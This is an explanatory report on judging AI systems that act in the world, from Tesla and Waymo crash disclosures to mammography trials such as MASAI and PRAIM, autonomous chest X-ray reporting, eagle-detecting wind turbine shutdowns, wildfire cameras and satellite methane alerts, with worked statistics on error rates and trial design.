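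*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in the United States in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in the redacted federal records.

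Without the descriptions, an outsider can count these crashes but can't sort them by cause. A Tesla might stop in a live lane because its software detected a phantom obstacle, because the driver failed to respond to warnings, or because of a mechanical fault. These causes need different remedies, and only the first is a perception error. Even if the system was on, it may not have caused the crash.

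Tesla does disclose some crash details. *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, from The Machine Record, reproduces a readable report from Dallas in September 2026, in which a car driving itself hit a pothole at about 29 mph. Waymo's school-bus filing explains a fault in a few paragraphs without revealing code, even though companies can reasonably want to protect their software from competitors.

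Some crash reports also arrive late, and others may be missing. In 2025 NHTSA began an audit after receiving many reports from Tesla several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company's statistics may leave out some of the worst crashes.

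### From the first incident to a lasting fix

Developers and regulators can catch a recurring failure early by counting rule violations and near misses as well as crashes. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opened the review of a petition about Tesla's robotaxis on the basis of four reports, none of which described a crash.

A car that fails to recognise a road closure may not log that it entered one. The developer can find these unlogged entries by comparing the routes its cars drove with road agencies' lists of planned closures. Cameras on school buses provide a similar check.

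Comparing two independent sources also gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose the developer's monitoring finds 20 illegal passes and the bus cameras find 15, with 12 found by both. The monitoring found 12 of the cameras' 15, or 80%, so its 20 are probably about 80% of the true total, which would be about 25. Together the sources found 23, leaving about two undetected. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to miss the same incidents, for example in heavy rain.

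The developer then needs to test the fix against every way the event can happen, not only the cause it has found. For school buses, the tests should include the remote assistants and run until the bus has retracted its stop arm. If the old software illegally passed one stopped bus in 100, the developer would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation to show a tenfold improvement. Slightly altered replays of the same few incidents would not count as independent.

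Until the fix has passed, the cars should stay out of the situations where they fail. Waymo did this within a day for floods, but its cars were still meeting school buses in Austin at pick-up time after the school district had asked it to stop. The restriction should be narrow, because some passengers will travel instead with human drivers, who crash more often on city streets. Keeping the cars away from schools for a few hours a day shifts far fewer passengers to human drivers than closing the service would. The developer should set the condition for lifting the restriction in advance, then return the cars in stages, starting with a few that have trained drivers on board.

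## Judging clinical imaging AI by trials and use

Road workers can report a driverless car the same day it enters a closed lane. But if screening software gives a low score to a woman with cancer, she may not find out she has it for two years, and her doctors may never connect the delay with the software. Hospitals therefore have to judge this software mostly from studies, many of which don't measure harm to patients.

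### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored images | Whether the program recognises disease in old images | How doctors would respond to its output |
| Reader study | Whether doctors read a set of test images better with the program | How they would read real patients' images, few of which show disease |
| Prospective use | Detection, recalls and workload in real patients | Whether the program caused the difference |
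| Randomised trial | Whether the program changed what happened to patients | Whether another version or hospital would get the same result |
| Monitoring after release | Whether performance lasts | What would have happened without the program |

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* tested a commercial program on 257,671 stored Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018, after excluding 5% of the collection because the image data were inadequate. A working clinic can't leave out the women whose images are inadequate. In studies of stored images, it is also hard to tell whether the program was right about women whom only it would have recalled. Nobody gave these women further tests at the time, so researchers have to wait to see who is later diagnosed.

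In reader studies, doctors read a test set that contains many cancers, and no patient depends on their answers. In one that *ESR Essentials* describes, AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. In real screening, a specificity of 79% would mean recalling about a fifth of healthy women, while the Swedish programme recalls about 1.5% of them. Doctors evidently read differently under test conditions.

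### What MASAI measured

MASAI provides the best evidence on AI in reading mammograms because it randomly assigned which women's images the software would score. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. In the AI group, they could always see the software's score for the exam, but they read each image before turning on the software's marks.

The table's first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three come from Gommers and colleagues, with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

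| Result | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
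| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

Radiologists using AI in breast cancer screening did 44% less reading, found more cancers and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. Sensitivity rose for women of all ages and breast densities. In extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hardest to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

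The unchanged specificity depended on the radiologists as well as the software. Under the trial's protocol, they were supposed to recall women with scores in about the top 1% unless the finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women. A hospital whose radiologists followed the software more closely could have many more false alarms.

### Why the trial doesn't show that interval cancers fell

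The researchers had agreed in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saved work, which is a ratio of 1.2. The ratio they found and its 95% interval are

0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) ≈ 0.65 to 1.18

The whole interval is below 1.2, so AI support met the target, a result called non-inferiority. But the interval also contains 1, the value for no difference. If AI had no effect on interval cancers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

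The trial narrowly met its target. By the same formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to 1.21. The target was also fairly lenient, because it allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, or about 350 more per million women screened. A country with too few radiologists might reasonably accept that risk, especially since the best estimate is that AI reduces interval cancers.

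A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% fall in interval cancers. England's EDITH trial will include nearly 700,000 women and cost £10 million over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun. With two equal groups and Swedish interval cancer rates, a trial of that size could probably detect a 15% fall. Women in England wait three years between screens, so they have more interval cancers, which makes a smaller fall easier to detect.

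Interval cancers are themselves a substitute measure for deaths, the outcome that matters most. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that they are a very good substitute. That is plausible because interval cancers tend to be aggressive, but MASAI has not measured deaths.

AI may prevent more missed cancers by choosing who gets an MRI scan. The ScreenTrustMRI trial studied women with clear mammograms whom an AI program rated as high-risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. This is strong evidence that MRI helps the women the program picked, but it doesn't show that the program picks better than a simpler rule, such as scanning every woman with very dense breasts.

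### When a low score removes the second reader

Suppose a woman has a faint tumour and the program scores her mammogram 6. In MASAI, one radiologist would read it instead of two, so there would be no second reader to catch the tumour if the first missed it. The program marks only exams that score 8 or more, so it would show no marks on hers. The radiologist would also see the low score, which could encourage automation bias.

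By a rough estimate, MASAI missed about six cancers by using one reader instead of two for exams with scores of 1 to 9. In its interim analysis, single readers found 36 cancers among about 36,800 of these exams. In the Danish stored images, the first reader found 63.7% of cancers and full double reading found 73.9%. If a second reader had helped as much in MASAI, the total would have been about 42. For comparison, the AI group as a whole found 41 more cancers than the control group. The real loss could be larger or smaller than six, because tumours with low scores are probably unusual in other ways.

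Researchers ran the version of Transpara used in MASAI on earlier mammograms from Norwegian women who later had breast cancer. Only 39.4% of the interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening, according to AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers*. Under MASAI's rule, only one reader would have examined the mammograms of the other 61%. Many of those tumours may have been invisible or not yet present, in which case a second reader would not have helped. Lång's team plans to check which of MASAI's own interval cancers were visible in retrospect, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

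The share of women who get a second reader also depends on where the program is used. Transpara is calibrated to give 10% of exams the top score, but in MASAI only 7.2% got it. The program also failed to score 0.7% of exams, which then got ordinary double reading.

### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

PRAIM, a German study, is more than four times the size of MASAI, but the radiologists chose when to use the software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and X-ray machines from five makers. The software, from the German company Vara, tags clearly unsuspicious exams as normal. It also has a "safety net" that alerts radiologists when they clear an exam it rates as highly suspicious.

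Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the exams tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The group without AI therefore received a larger share of suspicious images. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their planned analysis.

The researchers corrected for differences between the exams read with and without AI by weighting each exam by its estimated chance of ending up in the other group. Suppose two radiologists use AI for 80 of 100 normal-tagged exams and for 40 of 100 others. Each normal-tagged exam read with AI gets a weight of 0.2, and each one read without it gets 0.8, so each group counts as 16 exams. For the other exams, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so each group counts as 24. The two groups then have the same mix of normal-tagged and other exams.

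The weighting correction made a large difference. Before weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After weighting, they were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were higher with AI before weighting and slightly lower after it.

Weighting can balance the groups only on what the researchers recorded. The groups would still differ if radiologists also avoided the AI viewer for images that looked difficult in ways that neither the tag nor the choice of readers captured. Other statistical methods gave similar results, and a test with a sham intervention found almost no effect, as expected. The rise in detection is therefore probably real, but its size is less certain than it would be in a randomised trial. Vara employees were also among the researchers.

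The safety net gives more direct evidence. Radiologists who had cleared an exam changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women in these cases had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in exams that the program had tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the exams tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so its results don't show how many cancers both the program and the radiologists missed.

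### Finding cancers that would never cause harm

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, who may then have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy. It can make a program look better, because every cancer detected raises its sensitivity, even a harmless one. In MASAI, sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI and 262 / (262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it.

The AI group therefore had 420 known cancers and the other group 355. Because participants were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of tumours. Most of the difference of 65 is probably due to undetected tumours in the other group, some of which would never have been found. Without the extra 65 cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 76.9%.

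Later follow-up would normally help separate early detection from overdiagnosis, because cancers found early with AI should eventually appear in the group screened without it too. But many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. If women from that group now get AI-supported screening, it may detect the same kind of harmless cancers in them, and the number of cancers in the two groups will even out whether the extra cases were early detection or overdiagnosis.

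In 2023 an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that similar cancer grades in both groups would reduce the worry. Hernström and colleagues have since published the grades, and the results are mixed. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the slowest-growing kind. But there were also 21 more cancers of types with a worse outlook. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, for example, and the control group had six. In-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, increased only in the intermediate and high grades.

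*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, concludes that the extra cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That seems too confident given the grade I cancers. The number of large tumours is a better test, because finding harmless small ones can't reduce it. Across screening and interval cancers combined, the AI group had 82 tumours over 20 millimetres, 15% fewer than the other group's 96, but the confidence interval runs from 37% fewer to 14% more.

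Overdiagnosis is a greater worry in PRAIM. Detection of in-situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Some of those in-situ cancers would have become invasive, but nobody yet knows how many.

### One program in one country

The MASAI trial tested one version of one AI program on one make of X-ray machine, in a country that already recalls few women for further tests. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who was not involved in the trial, pointed out these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) and added that the people reading the X-rays had moderate to high experience. The trial also did not record race or ethnicity.

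The best reply is that other programs have also done well elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and a program found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In the South Korean study AI-STREAM, where one radiologist reads each exam, radiologists found 13.8% more with AI support. The review calculates a combined increase of 13%, with an interval from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more, but advises against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions.

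British results are similar. A Scottish evaluation called GEMINI found 10.4% more cancers with AI, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. O'Shea (2026) reports in *AI mammography tool boosts detection, cuts workload* that the software's maker took part and that the study combined live use with simulated workflows.

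*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports favourable results for Google's own system in the NHS. According to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, the system detected a quarter of interval cancers, but a third expert had to settle disagreements more often than with two human readers.

These studies make it likely that AI can improve breast screening in many places. They are weaker evidence for any particular product, because different programs make different errors, and shortcut learning can make a program fail at a new site. EDITH should help, since it will compare several AI tools at 30 sites, according to *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

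### Eye screening without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first program to issue a screening result without a clinician reading the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that developed it, and colleagues tested it in ten American primary care practices, where staff without eye-care training took the photographs.

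Among 819 patients with complete results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The program could grade the photographs of 96.1% of patients.

Photographs taken in clinics may be worse than those used in trials. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied a different retinopathy program in 11 Thai clinics and reported in 2020 that it rejected 21% of 1,838 images, some because the rooms were too bright. When the program rejected an image, nurses had to ask the patient to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease.

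Rejected images should count in a program's results. Suppose a clinic can't get a usable photograph for 20% of its patients and refers all of them. If it screens the rest with IDx-DR, which has a specificity of 90.7%, it would refer 27% of its healthy patients unnecessarily, so the specificity of the whole service would be 73%.

Even a correct result helps only if the patient acts on it. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or to an ordinary referral. All 81 in the AI group had the exam, while only 18 of the other 83 (22%) saw an eye specialist within six months. The program found signs of disease in 25 people, but nine of them did not see a specialist afterward. A clinic could reduce missed follow-up visits by booking the appointment before the patient leaves.

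### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Radiologists spend much of their time on X-rays that show nothing wrong. About 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. The paper proposes that software report the normal ones by itself, while clinicians could still request a radiologist's opinion. That safeguard works best when the patient's symptoms don't fit the report, because otherwise the clinician has no reason to ask.

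ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification for this use in 2022. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a Danish study from 2023, tested it on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients. (Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies the program.) ChestLink flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while radiologists had identified 72.3% in their original reports. This comparison overstates the program's advantage, because the program also flagged 72% of the normal X-rays.

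The most important error rate is the one among X-rays the program clears as normal. It cleared 120 normal X-rays and ten abnormal ones, so 7.7% of its normal reports would have been wrong, although only one of the ten was critical. Abnormal X-rays were unusually common in this study, at 72%. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease. If 10% showed disease and the program performed equally well, about 0.4% of its normal reports would be wrong.

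The same Danish group then studied 1,961 patients at four hospitals, according to RSNA's *Using AI to exclude pathology on xrays*. The program could clear between a quarter and a half of the unremarkable X-rays, depending on how cautiously it was set. It had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports, but its errors were on average more serious, perhaps because it had no information about why the patient had come.

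The latest evidence comes from a silent trial, in which a program runs on new patients' X-rays but nobody acts on its output. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, by Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), the program and radiologists agreed that 18.5% of X-rays were normal. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses, an estimated rate of 0.05%. They also removed 412 cases that software had mislabeled when reading the radiologists' reports. Without that correction, the program would have looked far worse.

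If 31 misses is a rate of 0.05%, the total is about 62,000 X-rays. If that was every X-ray in the trial, and the program cleared about a fifth of them, it missed something significant in roughly one of every 400 it cleared. That may still compare well with overworked radiologists or a month's delay, but the safest way to start would be to have radiologists reread a large sample of the X-rays the program clears.

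### Drafting the whole report

Newer models draft the radiologist's full report. At a 12-hospital American health system, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025) compared reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with their own earlier reports. Morton, in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, reports that the radiologists worked 15.5% more efficiently with the drafts, with no loss of accuracy. The time per X-ray fell from about 189 to 160 seconds.

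The comparison included only radiologists who had used at least ten drafts without a trainee. It excluded anyone who tried a few and gave up, so the average radiologist may save less time. The result also applies only to drafts that a radiologist corrects, so it doesn't support sending them out unread.

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, describes a large chest X-ray study that compared unedited AI drafts with radiologists' reports. Reviewers accepted 70.5% of the AI drafts and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. False findings appeared in 11.3% of the AI drafts and 9.7% of the radiologists' reports, and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. The gaps are small, but the reviewers' high rejection rate for human reports suggests that they often disagreed about what a good report contains, which would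 make a difference in serious errors harder to detect.

In another study, reviewers found 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable, according to ReachMD. The AI reports did worse under a stricter standard, and most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not think them reliable enough to replace their own. In AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, a researcher named Hong says invented findings are still common but expects developers to solve the problem soon.

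In the US, software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device even if a doctor checks its output. Models that draft reports are harder for regulators to assess than a program that looks for one disease, because a draft can mention hundreds of findings, some of which appear in only one X-ray in 1,000. Collecting 100 examples of such a finding would take about 100,000 X-rays, and even 100 examples give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. A developer could instead limit the model to findings it has been tested on and have it leave the others blank.

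### What cleared devices had to show

Most AI imaging programs reach the US market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which usually doesn't require a trial with patients. A new mammography program can therefore get clearance with a reader study or a test on stored images.

John Lin and colleagues (2025) read the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023. Only six reported data from randomised trials, three reported patient outcomes, and nearly half did not state the study design. The devices may have been tested better than this suggests, because the summaries may leave out evidence that the FDA saw, but a hospital choosing between two devices has only the public evidence.

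Recalls record some of the problems found after AI devices are authorised. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation had more recalls. This supports asking for validation but doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls, because the two groups of devices may differ in other ways.

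Only about 6% of the devices have been recalled, but this is weak evidence that the rest are safe. A radiologist who overrules a false alarm has little reason to report it, and a missed tumour may look like an ordinary human error. Lin and colleagues found reports of only 30 injuries and one death across all 691 devices.

### Updates and monitoring

AI programs change faster than trials can test them. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and replaced the underlying models three times. This resembles real use, but it means that the results come from a series of versions rather than the last one alone.

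In the US, a manufacturer can agree on future changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. For example, a plan might allow retraining for a new make of X-ray machine if sensitivity stays above 85% and no age group loses more than two percentage points. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the change goes beyond the plan, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

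The plans let patients get improvements sooner and make developers set the pass mark before seeing the results. However, the tests will often use stored images, so a program that did well in a randomised trial could be replaced by a version with much weaker evidence. A hospital can reduce this risk by running the new version silently beside the old one before switching.

Monitoring can then catch what the tests missed, although the most important outcomes are slow to appear. In Denmark's breast screening programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens after the programme adopted AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The figures are encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes, such as new machines or staff.

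One hospital can't monitor interval cancers well by itself. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year should expect about 35 interval cancers at the Swedish rate, but chance alone would usually put the number anywhere from 24 to 47. A 20% rise, to 42, would fall within that range, so screening programmes need to pool their results by software version.

Some warning signs appear much sooner. If the share of exams with the top score falls from 7% to 4% after a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, staff can notice within weeks. They can then send every mammogram to two radiologists until they find the cause.

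## Checking environmental monitoring that triggers action

Missed detections are harder to count in environmental monitoring than in cancer screening. A woman whose cancer the software missed will usually get a diagnosis eventually, so those running a screening programme can count its mistakes. Wind farm operators can count dead eagles only if somebody finds the carcasses, and a methane leak that every satellite misses may leave no record.

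### Stopping a turbine for an eagle

IdentiFlight's network of camera towers has to detect a bird, classify it and judge the risk of a collision before stopping a turbine. In a 2018 test at a Wyoming wind farm, McClure and colleagues found that the system detected 96% of the birds that human observers saw. It misclassified nine of 149 eagles (6%) and classified 287 of 1,013 other birds as eagles (28%). The observers recognised 98% of the other birds but only 69% of the eagles. The system took a median of 0.4 seconds to classify a bird as an eagle, at a median distance of 793 metres.

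McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, describe the shutdown rule at the same wind farm. The software surrounds each turbine with two imaginary cylinders, which for most of the study had radii of 150 and 350 metres. If it classifies a bird as an eagle with at least 90% confidence, it orders the turbine to stop as soon as the bird enters the inner cylinder. Between the two cylinders, it orders a stop only if the bird's speed and direction would lead to a collision within 10 seconds, a limit later raised to 15.

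An eagle flying straight at the turbine at 15 metres a second covers the last 150 metres in 10 seconds, but the blades take 30 seconds to slow, The Revelator reported. The rule therefore probably protects an eagle circling nearby better than one flying directly in. A Californian wind farm set the limit at 60 seconds, which allows more time but also stops turbines for more birds that would have turned away.

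*Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) reports a year-long study of the Californian system. The system recorded its stop orders without carrying them out, and biologists identified the birds from its images. The error rates below come from the published counts.

| Period | Eagles missed | Other objects called eagles |
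|---|---|---|
| Original software | 9% | 15% |
| New neural network | 31% | 4% |
| Same network, with oily residue on the camera windows | 35% | 9% |
| Windows replaced, older method able to overrule the network | 16% | 23% |
| Upgraded network | 10% | 16% |

After a year of changes, the system was slightly worse on both measures than at the start, although the birds and the weather also changed between periods. The percentages are based on individual images, so the system may have missed an eagle in one image and recognised it a second later.

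Only 850 of the 6,289 stop orders that the biologists could check were for eagles. Most of the rest were for ravens, which are far more common there. The false orders would have stopped turbines for 301 hours in total, or about 0.2% of the year for the 21 turbines involved. That seems like little downtime for protecting eagles, though the figure doesn't include the wear from repeated stopping.

### Whether fewer eagles died

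*Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (McClure, Roleck and colleagues, 2021) gave the first published estimate. It compared the Wyoming wind farm with a neighbouring one that had no such system and reported an 82% fall in eagle deaths, with an interval from 75% to 89%.

Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, estimated a 50% fall in eagle mortality, with an interval from an 89% fall to a 159% rise. They argued that the original analysis ignored how much deaths vary from year to year and assumed that the treated site would otherwise have changed exactly as the neighbouring site did. They also asked why seven of 42 reported deaths were missing from the data.

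The original team replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (2023) that people had found those seven carcasses outside the search areas or by chance, and that the reanalysis had ignored the neighbouring site. The first point is reasonable, because a fair comparison needs the same search method throughout. But the study had only one treated site, a limitation that the reply could not fix.

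Their 2022 update had already dealt with some of the criticisms by comparing 66 identical turbines at each site and leaving out the year the system was being installed.

| Eagle carcasses found | Treated site | Neighbouring site |
|---|---|---|
| Before (four years) | 18 | 7 |
| After (about 16 months) | 2 | 4 |

If deaths at the treated site had followed the neighbouring site's pattern, searchers would have found about 10 carcasses there afterwards (18 × 4/7). They found two, or 81% fewer. After correcting for carcasses that searchers miss, McClure and colleagues estimated an 85% reduction, but the interval ran from 12% to 100%. One more carcass at the treated site and one fewer at the neighbouring site would have cut the simple estimate from 81% to 61%. When the reduction is measured in eagles per year instead of as a percentage, the interval just includes zero. The system probably saves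 eagles in Wyoming, but the number is unknown.

Evidence from elsewhere comes mostly from operators. RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths* reports that a Tasmanian wind farm had no eagle deaths for more than 18 months after upgrading IdentiFlight, and that shutdowns reduced generation by about 1%. A gap that long would occur by chance about 5% of the time if the farm had previously killed two eagles a year, and 22% of the time if it had killed one. According to *Bird collisions with wind generators in China*, a 2026 review, performance assessments of bird-detection systems are scarce and sometimes proprietary.

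### When almost every image is empty

Wildfire cameras have a harder version of the raven problem. Suppose a network of 1,000 cameras takes one image a minute each, or 1.44 million images a day. Five fires start within view, and the software detects 90% of them, an average of 4.5. If it raises a false alarm on only one image in 10,000, it produces 144 false alarms a day:

4.5 / (4.5 + 144) ≈ 3%

So 97% of alarms are false, even though the software is right about 99.99% of images without smoke.

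Checking an alarm a second time helps if the checker can tell smoke from the causes of false alarms. Suppose there are 144 false alarms and 4.5 detected fires, and a checker compares each flagged image with the next one, rejecting 95% of the false alarms and keeping 90% of the fires. That leaves 7.2 false alarms and 4.05 fires, so 36% of the remaining alarms are real. But fog still looks like smoke a minute later. If fog or dust causes half the false alarms and the checker rejects none of those, about 76 false alarms remain and only 5% of the remaining alarms are real.

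A second sensor in a different place can do better. If a camera on another hill rejects 99% of the false alarms and confirms 80% of the fires, 71% of the confirmed alarms are real. But the network would then act on only 3.6 fires a day instead of 4.5, and a fog bank covering both hills could still cause false alarms from both cameras. The network should therefore use the second camera to rank alarms for a person to check, without discarding any. At 30 seconds each, a person could check all of the roughly 150 alarms in 75 minutes. Checking an alarm can be justified at a much lower probability of fire than sending a fire engine, by the same weighing of consequences that sets a car's braking threshold.

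Published tests can understate how many false alarms a detector would raise in use. In 2022 Anshuman Dewangan and colleagues tested SmokeyNet, a smoke detector, on images from Californian cameras. It took about three minutes to detect smoke after the smoke first appeared, and about 90% of its alarms were right. But around half the test images contained smoke. The results imply a false alarm on about 9% of clear images, or about 130 a day from a single camera taking an image a minute. A working system would need a much stricter threshold, or would have to wait for several alarms in a row, so it would detect some fires later.

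California's camera network has used AI since 2023. *TIME* reported that in its first two months the software identified 77 fires before anyone called 911. This is good evidence that the cameras can give an early warning, but to judge the system we also need to know how many false alarms it raised and how many fires it missed. To show that earlier warnings reduce the area burned, researchers would need to compare the results with those from similar places or periods without the software.

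Satellites cover land that has no cameras, but those that take images more often show less detail. American weather satellites in fixed positions above the equator image the mainland United States every five minutes, but each pixel in their fire data is at least two kilometres wide. The VIIRS instruments on lower satellites have 375-metre pixels but pass over a given place only a few times a day. Cloud can hide a fire from both, and hot ground or reflected sunlight can cause false alarms. FireSat, a planned network of more than 50 satellites, is meant to detect fires five metres across and revisit every place about every 20 minutes, but its first test satellite launched only in March 2025.

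### Methane alerts that reach a government

Methane is an invisible gas that traps much more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which uses more than a dozen satellites and notifies governments and companies of large leaks.

The satellites can detect only the largest leaks. Europe's Sentinel-2, for example, can usually detect a leak of one to three tonnes an hour over bright, even ground such as desert, but does worse over vegetation and water. Anna Vaughan and colleagues developed the AI program that MARS uses for Sentinel-2 and the American Landsat satellites. At sites it had not been trained on, the program detected 78% of plumes and had a false-positive rate of 8%. At those rates, if one image in 50 contained a plume, only about 17% of detections would be real, so analysts need to check them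 before anyone sends an alert.

MARS aims to send each alert within 15 days of the satellite image. Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026), in *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System*, report the results for oil and gas:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Plumes notified | More than 5,600 |
| Sources of those plumes | More than 1,500 |
| Sources for which MARS received an explanation | More than 170 |
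| Sources fixed | Nearly 25 |

On these figures, about 11% of the sources received an explanation and fewer than 2% had been fixed. The number fixed has since risen to 46, in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). The latest five account for 125,000 tonnes of methane. If that is one year's emissions, each source leaked almost three tonnes an hour on average.

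Few sources were fixed, but the other alerts may still have been correct. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues say that most of the plumes governments and companies explained came from short, permitted events, including planned work and emergency releases. These events may end before the alert arrives. Some repairs also take months or years. But operators have a reason to describe a leak as a permitted event, and those that reply may differ from those that don't.

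UNEP (2026) counts a response when someone investigates an alert and sends information back, which has happened for 13% of alerts. Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) adds in its headline that "most go unfixed". This is probably true of lasting leaks, but the response rate doesn't prove it, because an operator may repair a leak without replying or reply without repairing it. UNEP could get a better estimate by choosing 200 unanswered alerts at random and taking new satellite images of each site over several months.

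UNEP wants countries to respond to 80% of major leaks by 2030, a rate that ten countries have already reached. UNEP can encourage operators to act but can't compel them. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency's Super Emitter Program was designed to make operators investigate reports of very large leaks. In October 2026 the agency said it would propose rescinding the programme, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*.

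### Camera traps at new sites

Ecologists count animals with camera traps, which photograph whatever moves in front of them. Some cameras now send rangers live alerts about elephants near a village or people in a reserve. Each camera photographs the same trees and rocks thousands of times, so a program trained on the photos can learn to associate a species with a background.

In 2018 Sara Beery and colleagues trained a program on images from camera traps in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new images from the same cameras and 41% of images from cameras in new places.

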